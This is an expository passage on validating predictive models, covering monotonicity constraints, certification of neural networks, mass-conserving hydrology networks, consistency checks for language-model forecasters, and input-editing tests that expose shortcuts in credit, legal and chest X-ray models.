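Scientists who build simulations have a more developed account of the same problem. Yaman Barlas (1996) addressed it in *Formal Aspects of Model Validity and Validation in System Dynamics*, which concerns a method for simulating things like factories or populations as stocks and flows that feed back on one another. He distinguished purely correlational models, which only claim to reproduce data, from causal models, which claim to describe how a system works. Barlas held that a correlational model is valid if its output matches the data well enough, but that a causal model must also produce the right behaviour for the right reasons, because people use it to work out what would happen if they changed the system.

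This distinction helps clarify when a model's reasons matter, which banking guidance leaves rather vague. The asthma rule was good enough for forecasting deaths under a hospital's existing routines, but not for deciding whom to admit, because admission decisions change those routines.

Barlas put the tests in order. Direct structure tests come first. The modeller compares each equation with what people know about the real system, without running the simulation. For instance, the units on both sides must agree, and an equation for factory output should give zero when there are no workers. In structure-oriented behaviour tests, which come next, the modeller runs the whole model in ways that would reveal a structural flaw, such as under extreme conditions. The modeller measures how closely the output follows historical data only after the structure has passed. In Barlas's scheme, measuring this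 earlier wastes effort, because a causal model with the wrong structure is invalid however closely it fits the data.

The first group of tests is hard to apply to a neural network, because its weights have no names or units and it has no equation labelled "factory output" to compare with the factory. The second group is much easier to apply, because it requires only running the model under unusual conditions and having an expert who knows what should happen. Barlas accepted that validation involves judgement at every stage. He regarded it as gradually building confidence that a model is useful for its purpose, and thought no single test could prove a model correct.

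Hydrologists, who study how water moves through land, have found that a model's close fit to data can be misleading. In *Getting the Right Answers for the Right Reasons* (2006), James Kirchner criticised models with so many adjustable parameters that they can reproduce almost any record of river flow. Such a model is nearly certain to pass the usual test, so passing is little evidence that it has captured the processes underground. Kirchner called for more demanding tests and for models with as few parameters as possible, which have some chance of failing.

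Chemical tracers make one such test possible. A stream often rises within hours of a storm, and a model can match this by sending the rain quickly down the hillside. But chloride, which occurs naturally in rain, varies far less in many streams than in the rainfall. Much of the water in the swollen stream must therefore have been in the ground for a long time before the storm pushed it out. The chloride measurements can reveal that a model with accurate flow predictions is wrong about where the water came from, which more flow data would not. A hydrologist needs expertise before the test to know which measurement would distinguish two explanations.

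### How test-takers reach their answers

Educational testers have the same concern about people. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, list several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to. One is evidence based on response processes, meaning how test-takers arrive at their answers. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, its developers should find out whether students are reasoning about the problems or, like a model using a shortcut, applying a memorised procedure that happens to work on these questions. Scores earned with a memorised procedure are accurate records of correct answers, but they are a weaker guide to how those students would do on an unfamiliar problem.

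Researchers collect this evidence by asking students to think aloud, recording their eye movements, or timing their responses. They also check whether examiners grade essays on the intended criteria or reward neat handwriting. These records are only indirect evidence of thinking. Talking while working may change how a student works, and a long pause can mean careful reasoning or distraction. To judge whether the evidence supports the test, researchers first need a theory of how a competent person solves the problem, much as the lender needs a list of expected signs before checking a credit model.

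## Monotonicity constraints and other properties that can be proved

A lender's list of expected signs (whether each input should raise or lower the model's output) applies to every possible applicant, but a validator who draws curves or varies inputs checks it only on the cases in a sample. A monotonicity constraint requires that the output never falls (or never rises) when a given input rises and the others stay fixed. For some kinds of model, developers can prove that such a constraint holds for every possible combination of inputs. This proves part of the match between the model's responses and the expected ones, which testing a sample can't do.

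Formally, let x be the constrained input and z all the others. A model f is monotone increasing in x if

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′, for every z.

Where f has a slope, this means ∂f/∂x ≥ 0 everywhere. The output may stay flat.

A very small neural network shows how a test can miss a violation:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1).

Suppose a model gives applicants with 0, 1, 2 and 3 missed payments risk scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0. The first missed payment raises the score and each later one lowers it, so an applicant with three missed payments gets the same score as one with none. If nobody in the test data has missed more than one payment, the test results will all be consistent with the lender's theory that more missed payments mean higher risk.

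Violations are harder to find when there are several inputs. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, give an example from COMPAS, a set of Florida criminal records that researchers use to predict reoffending. They varied each of four conviction counts separately in one person's record, and the network's predicted risk moved in the right direction each time, but a combination of lower counts raised it. For example, suppose the predicted risk is 20% for someone with one conviction of each of two kinds, 15% if either conviction is removed, and 25% if both are. Removing one conviction from the original record lowers the predicted risk, as it should, so the violation appears only when both are removed.

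### Comparing two inputs

Domain theory often holds that one input should matter more than another. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this pairwise monotonicity and define a weak and a strong form. Let a be the input that should matter more and b the other. In both forms, adding an amount c to a must raise the output at least as much as adding it to b:

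f(a, b + c) ≤ f(a + c, b) for every c > 0, with all other inputs fixed.

The strong form requires this for all values of a and b, and the weak form only when a = b. In one of Chen and Ye's examples of the strong form, an additional felony should always raise the predicted risk of reoffending at least as much as an additional misdemeanour.

The weak form applies when experts can rank two inputs only if both start at the same value. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) gives the example of recent and older credit inquiries. One recent inquiry should count for more than one old inquiry. But it isn't clear whether five recent inquiries and no old ones are worse than two recent and three old, because the fifth recent inquiry may add little and a long run of inquiries may be a bad sign in itself.

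Chen and Ye (2023) use a made-up credit model to show why the strong form matters. The model counts payments more than 60 days late and payments 30 to 59 days late. The table compares the true risk of default with the predictions of an additive model like the one for pneumonia, with a separate curve for each count.

| More than 60 days late | 30–59 days late | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
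| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | **50%** |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

If nobody in the training data has one late payment of each kind, the additive model fits the data perfectly. Its predictions rise with each count, and it also passes the weak test, since a very late payment always raises the predicted risk of a borrower with a clean record more than a milder one does. But it fails the strong test, because a borrower with one of each has a predicted risk of 50% and could lower it to 40% by leaving the milder debt unpaid for another month. Chen and Ye add that later data might never expose the fault, because borrowers who understood the rule would avoid that combination.

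Additive models are poorly suited to strong pairwise monotonicity. The curve for very late payments would have to be at least as steep at its flattest point as the curve for milder ones is at its steepest. If the first curve goes flat anywhere, perhaps because a tenth very late payment gives the lender no new information, the second can't rise at all. Chen and Ye therefore model such pairs with a joint function of both inputs, which is harder to read than two separate curves.

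Developers can't rely on a model to learn these rules from the data. Chen and Ye (2022) note that recorded default rates do not always rise with the number of late payments. One possible reason is that lenders sell bad debts to collection agencies, which press hard for payment. Another is that people with poor records rarely get credit, so few of them appear in the data. The way an institution treats risky cases can hide the risk, as with asthma in the pneumonia records.

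### Building the property into the model

Banks often use boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree splits cases by questions such as "more than two missed payments?" and gives every final group a number. To keep the output from falling as missed payments rise, the training procedure rejects any split on that input that would give the group with more missed payments the lower number. It also keeps the numbers from later splits on the low side at or below the midpoint between the two groups' numbers, and those on the high side at or above it, so that later splits can't reverse the order. Each tree is then monotone in missed payments, and so is their sum, so the guarantee holds exactly for every possible case.

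The oldest way to make a neural network monotone is to require every weight to be zero or positive. If, in addition, no unit's output falls when its input rises, then raising an input to the network can't lower any later value. The small network above breaks this rule with its weight of −3. But the rule also excludes some networks that are monotone. If the −3 were −2, the score would rise to 2 and stay there, which is sensible for a risk that levels off. Liu and colleagues point out that networks with non-negative weights and max(0, ·) units can only compute convex functions, meaning curves whose slope never decreases, so they can't represent an effect that levels off.

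Other units reduce the problem. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, trained networks with non-negative weights on simulated data where the true effect was logarithmic, so it flattened out. With an S-shaped unit, the learned curve had a typical error of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. With max(0, ·) units, the error was 0.244 because the closest fit such a network could produce was an almost straight line.

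A lattice network uses a look-up table that stores an output for each corner of a grid of input values, and it interpolates between the corners. The four-cell table of default risks used earlier to explain Shapley values is a lattice. It is monotone in missed payments because 4% is less than 12% and 10% is less than 24%, and interpolation preserves the order. The developer only has to enforce such inequalities between neighbouring corners during training. But a grid with two values for each of K inputs has 2ᴷ corners, so practical designs combine many small grids. Liu and colleagues found that these deep lattice networks needed many parameters to perform well.

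A more recent design limits how steep the network can be. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, begin with a network g whose slope in each input always lies between −λ and λ. They ensure this by scaling down the weights in each layer so that the layers together can't amplify a change by more than λ. This makes λ a Lipschitz constant, the mathematical term for a cap on steepness. They then add λx for each input x that should increase the output:

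f = g + λx, so ∂f/∂x = ∂g/∂x + λ ≥ −λ + λ = 0.

The slope of f can be anything from 0 to 2λ, so the network can represent effects that level off. The guarantee needs no verification after training and also holds far outside the training data. Nolte and colleagues use units that sort their inputs instead of cutting off negative values, because ordinary units reduce the slope from layer to layer, which would keep the network from reaching the limits of its allowed range.

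The monotone network was developed for LHCb, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory that has to decide in real time which collisions to record. The physicists wanted the network to rate particles that travel farther before decaying as more interesting, even at distances missing from the simulated training data. An ordinary network rejected some of the particles that travelled farthest. The monotone network kept them, although it kept a few percent fewer of the wanted particles overall. LHCb now uses the design on a data stream of about 40 terabits per second.

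### Certifying a network after training

Developers can also train an ordinary network and check it afterwards. Liu and colleagues choose 1,024 random points at each training step and add a penalty if the slope in a constrained input is negative at any of them. The penalty makes violations rare but does not rule them out, since a violation may lie between the points. They therefore look for the lowest slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. If it is zero or more, they have proved the network monotone on that range. If not, they make the penalty ten times stronger and train again.

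The search is possible because a max(0, ·) unit is either on or off, and the slope of a network with one layer of such units depends only on which ones are on. In the small network above, let z₁ be 1 when the first unit is on and 0 when it is off, and define z₂ the same way for the second. The slope is 2z₁ − 3z₂. The lowest slope that an input can produce is −1, when both units are on. The formula gives −3 when only the second unit is on, but no input produces this, because any x above 1 turns on both units. Since the slope can be negative, the certificate fails, and the search also returns an x where this happens.

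This is a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each extra unit doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so 100 units give about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out huge groups of patterns at once, and Liu and colleagues certified networks with 100 units in under four seconds on a 48-core computer. But they consider an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables. A solver that stops early can still give a lower limit for the slope. If that limit is zero or more, the proof is complete, but a negative limit doesn't show whether the slope ever falls below zero.

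For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues certify two layers at a time, because a network is monotone if every pair of layers is. They train each pair to be monotone separately. This excludes some monotone networks, since violations in different layers can cancel out, but far fewer than a ban on negative weights would. One of their certified networks was monotone even though 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from constrained inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

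*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes another way to check monotonicity. A network of max(0, ·) units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear in each one, so a program can visit every region and check the sign of the slope. It also shows where the violations are, which helps an expert judge whether they matter. But the number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Some researchers instead run a solver at every prediction and correct the output when necessary. Nolte and colleagues say this method also slows down sharply as networks get larger.

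A certificate covers one set of weights, so the developer has to prove the property again after retraining the model. A model with the property built in keeps it through any retraining.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Many papers on monotone networks compare them only with other monotone models. On COMPAS, Liu and colleagues' certified network was right 68.8% of the time, against 67.3% for a network with non-negative weights. Nolte and colleagues later reached 69.3% with 37 parameters, compared with the certified network's 23,112. These results help a developer choose a monotone method, but they don't show how much the constraint itself reduces accuracy.

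Measuring how much accuracy a monotonicity constraint loses requires comparing a constrained model with an unconstrained one. Nair and colleagues found no loss in their simulated credit data, and Chen and Ye (2022) report that their monotone additive networks were as accurate as unconstrained networks on two public credit datasets. Tan also found almost no loss in simulations of five types of risk, where the AUC of the monotone model differed from that of two unconstrained networks by between −0.0004 and +0.0038. However, Tan had generated the data from monotone rules, so the constraint was true by design. Even so, the unconstrained networks each violated it more than 1,000 times on ordinary test data, and far more often when Tan pushed the inputs beyond the training range.

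Results on real data were less encouraging. A companion paper, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026), used records of 458,913 American Express customers. It scored models with a metric from a public competition, which combines how well a model ranks customers with how many defaulters it puts in the riskiest 4%. An unconstrained model with 188 input columns scored 0.783. Keeping only the 87 columns with a usable direction, and constraining all of them, lowered the score by about 0.014. Allowing only 15 summary inputs that an auditor could easily review lowered it by about 0.090.

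Most of these losses may come from dropping information rather than from the constraint itself, but Tan's figures don't separate the two effects. Fluctuations in a customer's balances and arrears help to predict default, but they don't rise steadily with the amounts owed, so a strictly monotone model has to leave them out. In one comparison, adding only this kind of input, without constraining the sign of its effect, raised the score by 0.009 to 0.010.

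The unconstrained American Express model's predictions moved against the expected direction on 9% to 15% of the upward changes that Tan tried. Tan had taken the expected directions from part of the data, not from lending theory, so some of the violations may be real exceptions to an average pattern.

Tan also argues that the useful comparison for banks, unlike the usual one, is between two monotone systems, one with summaries chosen by an analyst and one that learns them. Many banks already feed simple summaries, such as the highest balance in the past year, into boosted trees with sign constraints, and this whole system is monotone without any new method. Learned features raised the American Express score by 0.004 to 0.005 when the rest of the model used only the 15 summaries, but did not significantly improve the free model with 188 columns. Both papers are by the same author, so they do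 not independently confirm each other.

These results suggest that imposing a true constraint reduces accuracy little or not at all. The loss comes from a policy that admits only inputs whose direction of effect is known.

### Forcing a network to conserve water

Hydrologists have tried building in a much stronger piece of theory than the direction of an effect, the law that water doesn't appear or vanish. Their standard learned model, the LSTM (long short-term memory), is a network that carries stored numbers from one day to the next and uses them with the weather to predict a river's flow. *MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) redesigns the LSTM so that the stored numbers are amounts of water.

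Each day the network divides the new rain among its stores in fractions that add up to one. It moves water between the stores by the same rule, then releases a fraction of each store and keeps the rest. If the stores hold 10 mm, 5 mm of rain falls and the network releases a fifth of each store, then 3 mm leave and 12 mm remain. Whatever fractions the network learns, the stored water equals the initial amount plus all the rain minus all the outflow. Hoedt and colleagues proved this by induction over the days.

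They trained the network on ten years of data from 447 river basins and compared it with an ordinary LSTM and traditional models. The table gives medians over the basins. A fit of 1 is perfect, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0.

| Model | Overall fit | Bias in the highest 2% of flows | Bias in the lowest 30% of flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.744 | −14.7% | −24.7% |
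| Ordinary LSTM | 0.763 | −15.7% | +36.3% |
| Traditional model with the best fit | 0.676 | −18.5% | +18.3% |

Constraining the model to conserve water made its overall fit slightly worse but improved its estimates of peak flows, which matter most for flood warnings. This improvement was small but statistically significant (p = 0.025).

Later work by several of the same researchers found the opposite for floods. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested the networks on rare, very large events, including some more extreme than any in the training data. Both networks remained relatively accurate compared with two traditional models, but the mass constraint made predictions of extreme events less accurate. The two studies measured performance at high flows differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but there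 is no reliable evidence that the constraint helps with floods.

Enforcing conservation of mass can make a network's predictions worse, perhaps because the law applies to the water in the basin, while the network receives only measurements of it. If 100 mm of rain falls and the gauges record 80 mm, a network that conserves the recorded rain can't account for the missing 20 mm. A network without this constraint can learn that the basin's rivers carry more water than the gauge readings would imply.

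In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation with two rainfall datasets that differ in total long-term rainfall. They found that strict conservation seems to harm overall skill, and that networks without this constraint learn to correct for biases in the data. But they concluded that this accounts for only a small part of the networks' lead over traditional models.

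The conservation proof also doesn't show that the model sends water to the right places. Hoedt and colleagues note that the network can keep water in a store indefinitely and can learn to use one store to collect any excess. In a real basin, much of the rain evaporates. A network could put that water in the collecting store, along with any rain that the gauges had recorded by mistake, and still conserve the total. Kirchner's chloride measurements, which show how long water has been underground, could still prove such a model wrong about where the water went.

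### What a proof of monotonicity leaves open

A proof of monotonicity establishes the direction of an effect but puts no lower limit on its size. A model that ignores missed payments is monotone in them, because its output never falls when they rise, and so is a model that adds a thousandth of a percentage point for each one. Pairwise constraints help a little by fixing which of two effects is larger, and the Lipschitz design sets an upper limit of 2λ on the slope.

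Even when the direction of an effect is guaranteed, getting its size wrong can make predictions worse. Tan trained models on US mortgages issued up to 2005 and tested them on mortgages issued from 2007 to 2009. The share of loans that went seriously into arrears rose from 1.3% for those issued in 2004 to 9.8% for those issued in 2007. The learned monotone features helped or harmed predictions depending on the random seed, although their direction was guaranteed. Tan then let unemployment and house prices control how strongly a borrower's arrears counted and for how long, while keeping the direction fixed. AUC on the crisis loans rose by 0.015 to 0.021 at the mortgage company Fannie Mae and by 0.006 to 0.013 at its counterpart Freddie Mac.

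The condition that other inputs stay fixed is a bigger problem, because in practice they rarely do. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, warn developers to watch for cases where this condition makes no sense. For example, a borrower who stops paying will have more late payments and, as interest builds up, a larger balance. Nair and colleagues' credit model required predicted risk to move in a set direction with the number of late accounts, but not with total balance, and for one refused applicant a higher balance lowered the predicted risk. A proof for late accounts alone therefore does not guarantee that the predicted risk rises when someone stops paying.

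Proxy variables are a related problem. A rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would have removed the known fault from the pneumonia model. But if the records had also listed inhaler prescriptions, a network could have learned that people with inhalers survive, and most people with asthma would still have received a low score. A monotonicity constraint covers only the inputs it is applied to, and even those inputs can be proxies, so proving that a model is monotone does not show that it relies on the right causes.

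Many relations have no fixed sign. For example, both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. If experts know the turning point, a developer can require the predicted risk to decrease up to that point and increase after it, but experts often don't know it. Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should respect the directions that experts expect. This is reasonable for late payments, but if experts have the sign wrong, the constraint guarantees the mistake for every applicant.

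### Consistency checks on language models

Almost none of this carries over directly to language models. Their input is text, so there is no column for missed payments whose effect a developer could restrict to one direction. A tester can change "two missed payments" to "three" in a loan application, but the effect this should have depends on the rest of the text, which might say that the bank had made an error. Frontier systems, with billions of weights, are also too large for exact certification, which becomes impractical at around a thousand on-off units. Researchers have built proofs from a network's internal mechanism, but only for small models.

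A partial solution is to constrain only the last step. Liu and colleagues did this with chest X-rays. An ordinary image network turned the X-ray into a list of numbers, and a certified network combined these with the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations. The predicted chance of disease could never fall as either the age or the number of examinations rose. A lender could similarly have a language model read an application and pass the number of missed payments to a monotone credit model. The proof would cover the credit model but not whether the language model had counted the missed payments correctly.

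For language models, researchers have turned to rules that connect several answers. For instance, the chance that an event happens by 2030 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2028. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for violations of such rules in tasks where the right answer is hard to determine. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, predicted that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible for a record. An AI system making bail decisions violated monotonicity by granting bail to one defendant only after the researchers edited the text to add a felony to the defendant's history.

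*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues (2024), measures how serious an inconsistency is. Suppose a model gives a probability F(P) that an event will happen and, when asked separately, F(¬P) that it won't. The two should add up to 1. If they don't, a trader who bets against the model can make a profit whatever happens, and the size of this guaranteed profit is the measure:

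V = −2 ln[ √(F(P)(1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(¬P)) ].

A model that answers 60% and 40% gets V = 0, while 60% and 60% gives about 0.04, and 90% and 90% about 1.02. V is larger for the same gap when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Answers of 50% and 46% fall four points short of 100%, as do answers of 1% and 95%, but the second pair has a V about ten times as large. This is reasonable because a 95% chance that an event won't happen implies a 5% risk that it will, which is five times the 1% the model gave.

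These checks don't require known outcomes, so validators can apply them today to a forecast about 2040, which is impossible with outcomes analysis. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But a model can pass these checks and still be useless. One that answers 50% to every question always passes the negation check, and one that ignores missed payments satisfies a monotonicity constraint on them.

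Consistency checks are tests, not proofs. When a model passes every check, the 3/n rule gives only an upper bound on its failure rate, and only for questions like those in the test. The GPT-4 results are also weak evidence about current frontier systems, which are several generations newer and may fail on different questions or much less often.

A developer can guarantee that a forecaster passes the negation check by asking it for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, then replacing them with a compromise value p for the event and 1 − p for the opposite. Paleka and colleagues provide a formula for p, which gives 50% when both answers are 60%. The published forecasts then always add up to 100%, but the underlying model still gives the same two incompatible answers.

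## Causal validity checks by changing the inputs

A causal validity check changes one part of the input and compares how the model's output changes with what we would expect from causal knowledge of the domain. If a model's diagnosis changes when someone swaps a small letter in the corner of an X-ray, the model was using the letter, which no radiologist would accept as a reason for a diagnosis.

The word "cause" can refer to two relations here, which people often confuse. The first is between an input and the model's output. If changing the asthma entry in a pneumonia record from no to yes lowers the predicted risk, asthma is a cause of the prediction. Anyone who can run the model can test this in seconds. The second is between asthma and the patient's survival. Establishing it takes a clinical trial or existing medical knowledge, because experiments on the model reveal nothing about it.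 A validator needs to know both relations, because the fault in the asthma rule is a mismatch between them.

### Telling a cause from its stand-in

In an invented example, a hospital wants to predict which patients will need intensive care from two yes-or-no inputs. Low blood oxygen is a medical reason for intensive care. Arrival by ambulance is a stand-in for severe illness, since very ill people tend to call one. The test data cover 1,000 patients.

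| Low oxygen | Came by ambulance | Patients | Needed intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 360 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| No | No | 500 | 25 |

An "oxygen model" that predicts intensive care whenever oxygen is low is right for 360 + 25 + 25 + 475 = 885 patients. An "ambulance model" that uses only how the patient arrived is also right for 885, so both score 88.5% on the test. To distinguish them, we can change only the ambulance entry for a patient who had low oxygen and came by ambulance. The oxygen model's prediction stays the same and the ambulance model's flips. Changing only the oxygen entry has the opposite result.

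The difference starts to matter if the ambulance crews go on strike and everybody arrives by car. With otherwise identical patients, the oxygen model is still right 88.5% of the time. The ambulance model now predicts intensive care for nobody, so it is right only about the 565 patients who didn't need it.

A tester has to try the edit on different kinds of patients, of which there are only four here, because a single edit can be misleading. For example, a model that predicts intensive care only for patients who have low oxygen and arrived by ambulance also scores 88.5%. If the tester changes the ambulance entry for a patient with normal oxygen, the prediction stays the same, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the model ignores ambulances.

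### Counterfactual invariance

A photograph or a paragraph has no separate entry for the stand-in, so the usual definition is about what the input would have been. Let x(s) be the input that would have been recorded if the stand-in had the value s and everything it doesn't affect had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to the stand-in if

f(x(s)) = f(x(s′)) for every case and any two values s and s′.

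Changing how a patient travelled can have effects that editing the ambulance column does not. If the patient had come by car, the journey might have taken longer and their oxygen might have fallen further by the time it was measured. The oxygen model could then give a different answer, so it isn't strictly invariant to the ambulance, even though it doesn't use the ambulance column as an input. Few doctors would object, because lower oxygen is a real reason for the answer to change. A validator therefore has to decide which routes of influence are legitimate before calling a failure of invariance a fault.

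Invariance alone is not enough, because a model that always gives the same answer is invariant to everything. A second test changes the real cause enough to change the right answer, and checks that the model's answer changes too.

### A benefit rule with six conditions

Law suits these checks well, because a statute lists the conditions that a decision should depend on. In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

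- being at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man)
- having paid at least four of the last five contributions
- being married to the patient
- not being absent from the UK
- having less than £3,000 in capital
- living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient

The effect of distance reverses with the type of patient, so no single monotonicity constraint on distance could express the last condition.

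Bench-Capon generated 2,400 artificial applicants, half of them eligible, and added 52 irrelevant inputs to the 12 that matter. Networks trained on these data were right about 99% of the time on new applicants of the same kind. But the ineligible applicants failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions, and a rule that checked only four would have been right 98.95% of the time. Bench-Capon then made a harder set, in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy dropped to between 72% and 77%. Further tests showed that the networks had not learned the conditions on age and distance.

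In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment 50 times with modern software and also tried training on 50,000 applicants. They built a separate test set for each of the two suspect conditions. In the age set, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so the right answer depends only on age and sex. The table gives mean accuracy for the smaller networks; larger ones did about as well.

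| Training applicants | Ordinary test | Fail exactly one condition | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and patient type matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| 2,400 failing at most one | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 failing at most one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

In the age set, 57.5% of applicants are ineligible, so refusing everyone would have scored higher than the network in the top row. Its 50% on distance is no better than chance. An official who saw only the 99% score would have had no sign of either fault.

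Twenty times as much ordinary data helped less than the same number of better-chosen applicants. In the ordinary data, someone who is too young for the benefit nearly always fails another condition as well, so the network gains little by learning about age. The conditions themselves weren't too hard to learn, since networks learned both age and distance almost perfectly, even from ordinary data, when Steging and colleagues cut the rule down to those two.

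The dedicated sets also show the age at which a network starts accepting applicants. After training on the harder applicants, Bench-Capon's networks began to accept women at about 45 and men at about 50, some 15 years too early. The modern networks, trained on 50,000 such applicants, began to accept both at the correct ages.

Steging and colleagues then used a real law, the Dutch rule on when someone who causes damage must pay for it. In their version, ten yes-or-no facts determine the answer, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of them had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, but a lookup table could achieve the same. Networks trained on about 35% of the cases still scored 98% to 99% on the general test. The law also requires that the act be imputable to the person, for instance through fault. In cases where only this requirement failed, the correct output was 0, but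 the networks' average output was 0.875, so the requirement had little effect on their output. This problem was partly obscured even on the test dedicated to the requirement, where accuracy was above 90%, because the act was imputable in 87.5% of the test cases.

These data are artificial and follow a known rule, and their inputs can vary freely, which real inputs rarely do. The experiments show that a model can score 99% while ignoring a third of the conditions in a rule, and that someone who knows the rule can find the gap with a few thousand well-chosen cases. They don't show how often such gaps occur in practice.

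### Chest X-rays and the letters in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease very accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what they relied on. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

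Following the earlier work, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 112,120 X-rays of other patients. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection compiled largely from figures in scientific papers, while the others came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any difference between the two sources to identify COVID-19 patients. The researchers also assembled a second dataset in which both groups came from the same region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer such shortcuts.

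The networks reached an AUC of 0.992 on held-back images from the first dataset, but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data transferred no better, scoring 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on the other dataset. Simpler models showed a similar drop. The drop also remained when the only positive cases in the test were those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, which makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

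A drop in accuracy shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify it. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, a form of feature attribution for images, to find regions that seemed to influence the output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the image borders, the shoulders, and the letters that radiographers place on the film to mark left or right. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

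They then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted probability from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the network didn't use only the letters. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the log-odds by about 6.5.

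Any clumsy edit might change a network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Very few of these swaps had as large an effect as swapping the letters or the shoulders (p between 0.001 and 0.005). This control makes the results evidence of what the network relies on, rather than merely suggestive, although the published figures are for individual images and don't measure how much the letters matter on average.

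Testing at another hospital is the usual defence against shortcuts, and here it did expose a problem. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so part of the remaining 0.76 may also have come from shortcuts. They infer from several results, without measuring it directly, that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance.

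An earlier study of ordinary pneumonia shows how much a model can gain by using the hospital system as a stand-in for disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from two hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates. A trivial model that ranked patients only by the average rate in their hospital system, without using the X-rays, reached an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both systems reached 0.931 on data from those systems and 0.815 on data from a third.

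Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up on COVID-19 X-rays, used "detective" networks, each built to respond only to a particular nuisance, such as sharpness. If a detective can tell positive from negative images, a diagnostic model could use that nuisance as a shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can only find shortcuts based on nuisances for which someone has built a detective.

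### Do causal inputs make a model travel better?

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the advice to give a model only the inputs that cause the outcome, and its results are the most serious evidence against that advice. The advice seems reasonable because a causal mechanism should work the same way everywhere, while a stand-in for a cause may stop working at another hospital.

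The researchers took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They divided each dataset into domains, such as groups of patients, so that they could train models on some domains and test them on another. For every task, they used published research to sort the inputs by causal role. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. Few inputs were classed as strictly causal, with only five out of 7,491 for deaths in hospital and four out of 23 for income.

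In all 16 tasks, models that used every input performed best on both familiar and new domains, up to statistical error. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy when moved to new domains, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal inputs improved accuracy on new domains in all five tasks that had such inputs. Special training methods meant to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary methods trained on the causal or arguably causal inputs.

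Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 to check them, partly because they expected to have misclassified some inputs. Moving a single input between lists hardly ever changed the conclusion. The one exception counted against the causal view. Models predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly did better on new domains when they weren't given the skill the question tested, although that skill is plainly a cause.

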